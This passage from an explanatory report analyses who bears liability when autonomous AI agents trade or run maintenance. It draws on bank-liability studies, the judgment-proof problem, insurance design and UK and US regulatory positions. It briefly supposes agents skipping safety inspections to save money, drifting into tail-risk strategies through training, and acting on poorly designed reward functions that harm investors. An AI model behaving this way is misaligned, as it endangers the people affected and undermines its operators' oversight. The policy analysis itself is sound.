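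This is better evidence than a comparison of cautious and reckless bankers, because few people would decide when to marry based on a bank's lending policy. Managers who married later may have been younger, which could also affect their choices. But the effects were largest where the law had reduced a banker's liability the most, and age alone would not explain this pattern. Koudijs and colleagues also found no evidence that limiting liability increased investment in the surrounding counties, so in this case the extra risk brought no visible benefit to the local economy.

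Some US states once required the shareholders of a failed bank to pay in more money, often up to the face value of their shares. Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, in *Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure*, compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had only limited liability were 29% more likely to get into distress. The states may have differed in other ways, but the result is consistent with the one from New England.

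Both studies are about people who had wealth to lose and knew they could lose it. An AI agent meets neither condition, so liability has to work through the people and companies behind it.

### Parties that cannot pay

Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyses what happens when people can't pay for all the harm they cause. They treat any loss larger than their assets as if it were equal to their assets. They therefore take too little care, do too much of the risky activity and have less reason to buy insurance.

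The maintenance agent described earlier saves $20,000 a month by skipping inspections, at a 1% monthly risk of a $3 million breakdown. If the damage falls on neighbours who can sue, an operator with $3 million expects to pay them $30,000 a month for skipping inspections, so it has them done. An operator with $1 million can lose only that much, so it expects to pay $10,000 and skips them. Liability gives an operator enough reason to inspect only if it has at least $2 million. If the breakdown were ten times as costly but ten times as rare, the average damage would be the same, but the operator would need $20 million. Liability is therefore weakest against the rare, very large losses that this problem involves.

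An AI agent owns nothing, so there is no point in suing it. Suing the operator works only if the operator has enough money, and a company could avoid much of the liability by setting up a separate, thinly funded business for each agent. The developer often has more money but may have had no say in how much leverage a customer allowed. Making developers pay for every loss would encourage them to test their agents better, but also to withdraw useful products or forbid customers from using them to trade. It makes more sense to hold each party responsible for what it controls, such as the developer for the training, the platform for faulty software and the operator for the leverage, although it would be difficult to prove who caused a particular loss.

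#### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance would guarantee that someone could pay, and it would give the insurer a reason to inspect the agent. If the insurer charges the factory's operator $30,000 a month without inspections and almost nothing with them, even an operator with no assets will pay $20,000 for them.

This depends on the insurer being able to see whether the agent does the inspections. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless operators the same premium. An operator with $3 million would have inspected without insurance, but then has no reason to inspect. Flat premiums caused the same problem for the insurers of US savings and loan institutions.

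Failures that hit many operators at once are harder to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 such factories. If breakdowns occur independently, claims average $30 million a month and exceed $60 million less than once in 500 months. If all the agents use the same model and share a fault that causes every breakdown at once, the insurer has no claims in a typical month but owes $3 billion in the month the fault appears. The insurer would be collecting steady premiums while exposed to a rare, very large loss, which is itself a tail-risk strategy. Regulators would need to make it hold enough capital to pay, and the cost of that capital would raise premiums for every operator.

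### Who answers for a trading agent

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) sets out its expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Financial firms that use agents, and their senior managers, keep their regulatory obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). Technology companies that build agents may also need FCA authorisation. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale.

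The UK's Senior Managers Regime requires named individuals to take "reasonable steps" to stop their part of a firm from breaking the rules. Mills argues that this personal accountability could discourage firms in a technological race from pursuing growth at all costs and treating fines as a business expense. The New England evidence supports this, although a manager who can show reasonable steps has much less to fear than a banker who stood to lose his household's wealth.

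Mills expects the regime to work well while AI only advises people. It is harder to apply when an agent acts within set boundaries and people only monitor it, because managers may struggle to show that they had meaningful control. None of the firms that responded to the review wanted to abandon the regime, but many wanted clearer guidance on what counts as a reasonable step. Regular crash tests and limits on leverage would be obvious candidates for such steps.

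In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission and FINRA, which oversees brokers, both say that a firm's obligations are the same whatever technology it uses, according to Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). In FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert lists poorly designed reward functions among the risks of AI agents because they could lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors, firms or markets, but the article creates no new requirements.

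Under Robinhood's terms, customers "assume all risk" for trades by their agents. That gives them a reason to be careful with their own money, but most can't inspect a model or test it in a simulated crash. The terms also don't settle the legal obligations of the developer or the broker. According to LexBlog, it is unclear which of them, if either, would count as an investment adviser when an agent picks trades by itself.

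Some US rules also depend on intent. For example, spoofing means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before anyone can accept it. If an autonomous agent placed the order, nobody may have had that intention. The same problem would arise if an agent picked up a tail-risk strategy through training or selection. Limits on leverage avoid this problem because an overseer can enforce them without proving intent.

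Regulators have started to doubt that existing rules are enough. The Bank of England had said for years that they were, but Breeden's speech in June 2026 departed from that position. That month the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, proposed 12 practices for using AI safely, according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The practices include setting clear boundaries on what AI may do, but GMA Network reports that they are not binding.

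Firms that would deploy agents object mainly to uncertainty about who would pay for an agent's mistakes. UK Finance (2025), which represents British banks, points out that a mistake by one agent can spread through a chain of others, making it hard to find the source and assign liability. It wants regulators, government and industry to clarify the rules. Regulated firms also told Mills that unregulated AI platforms can influence customers in similar ways without the same obligations. If stricter rules applied only to regulated firms, some customers might move to those platforms and lose the protection the rules were meant to provide.
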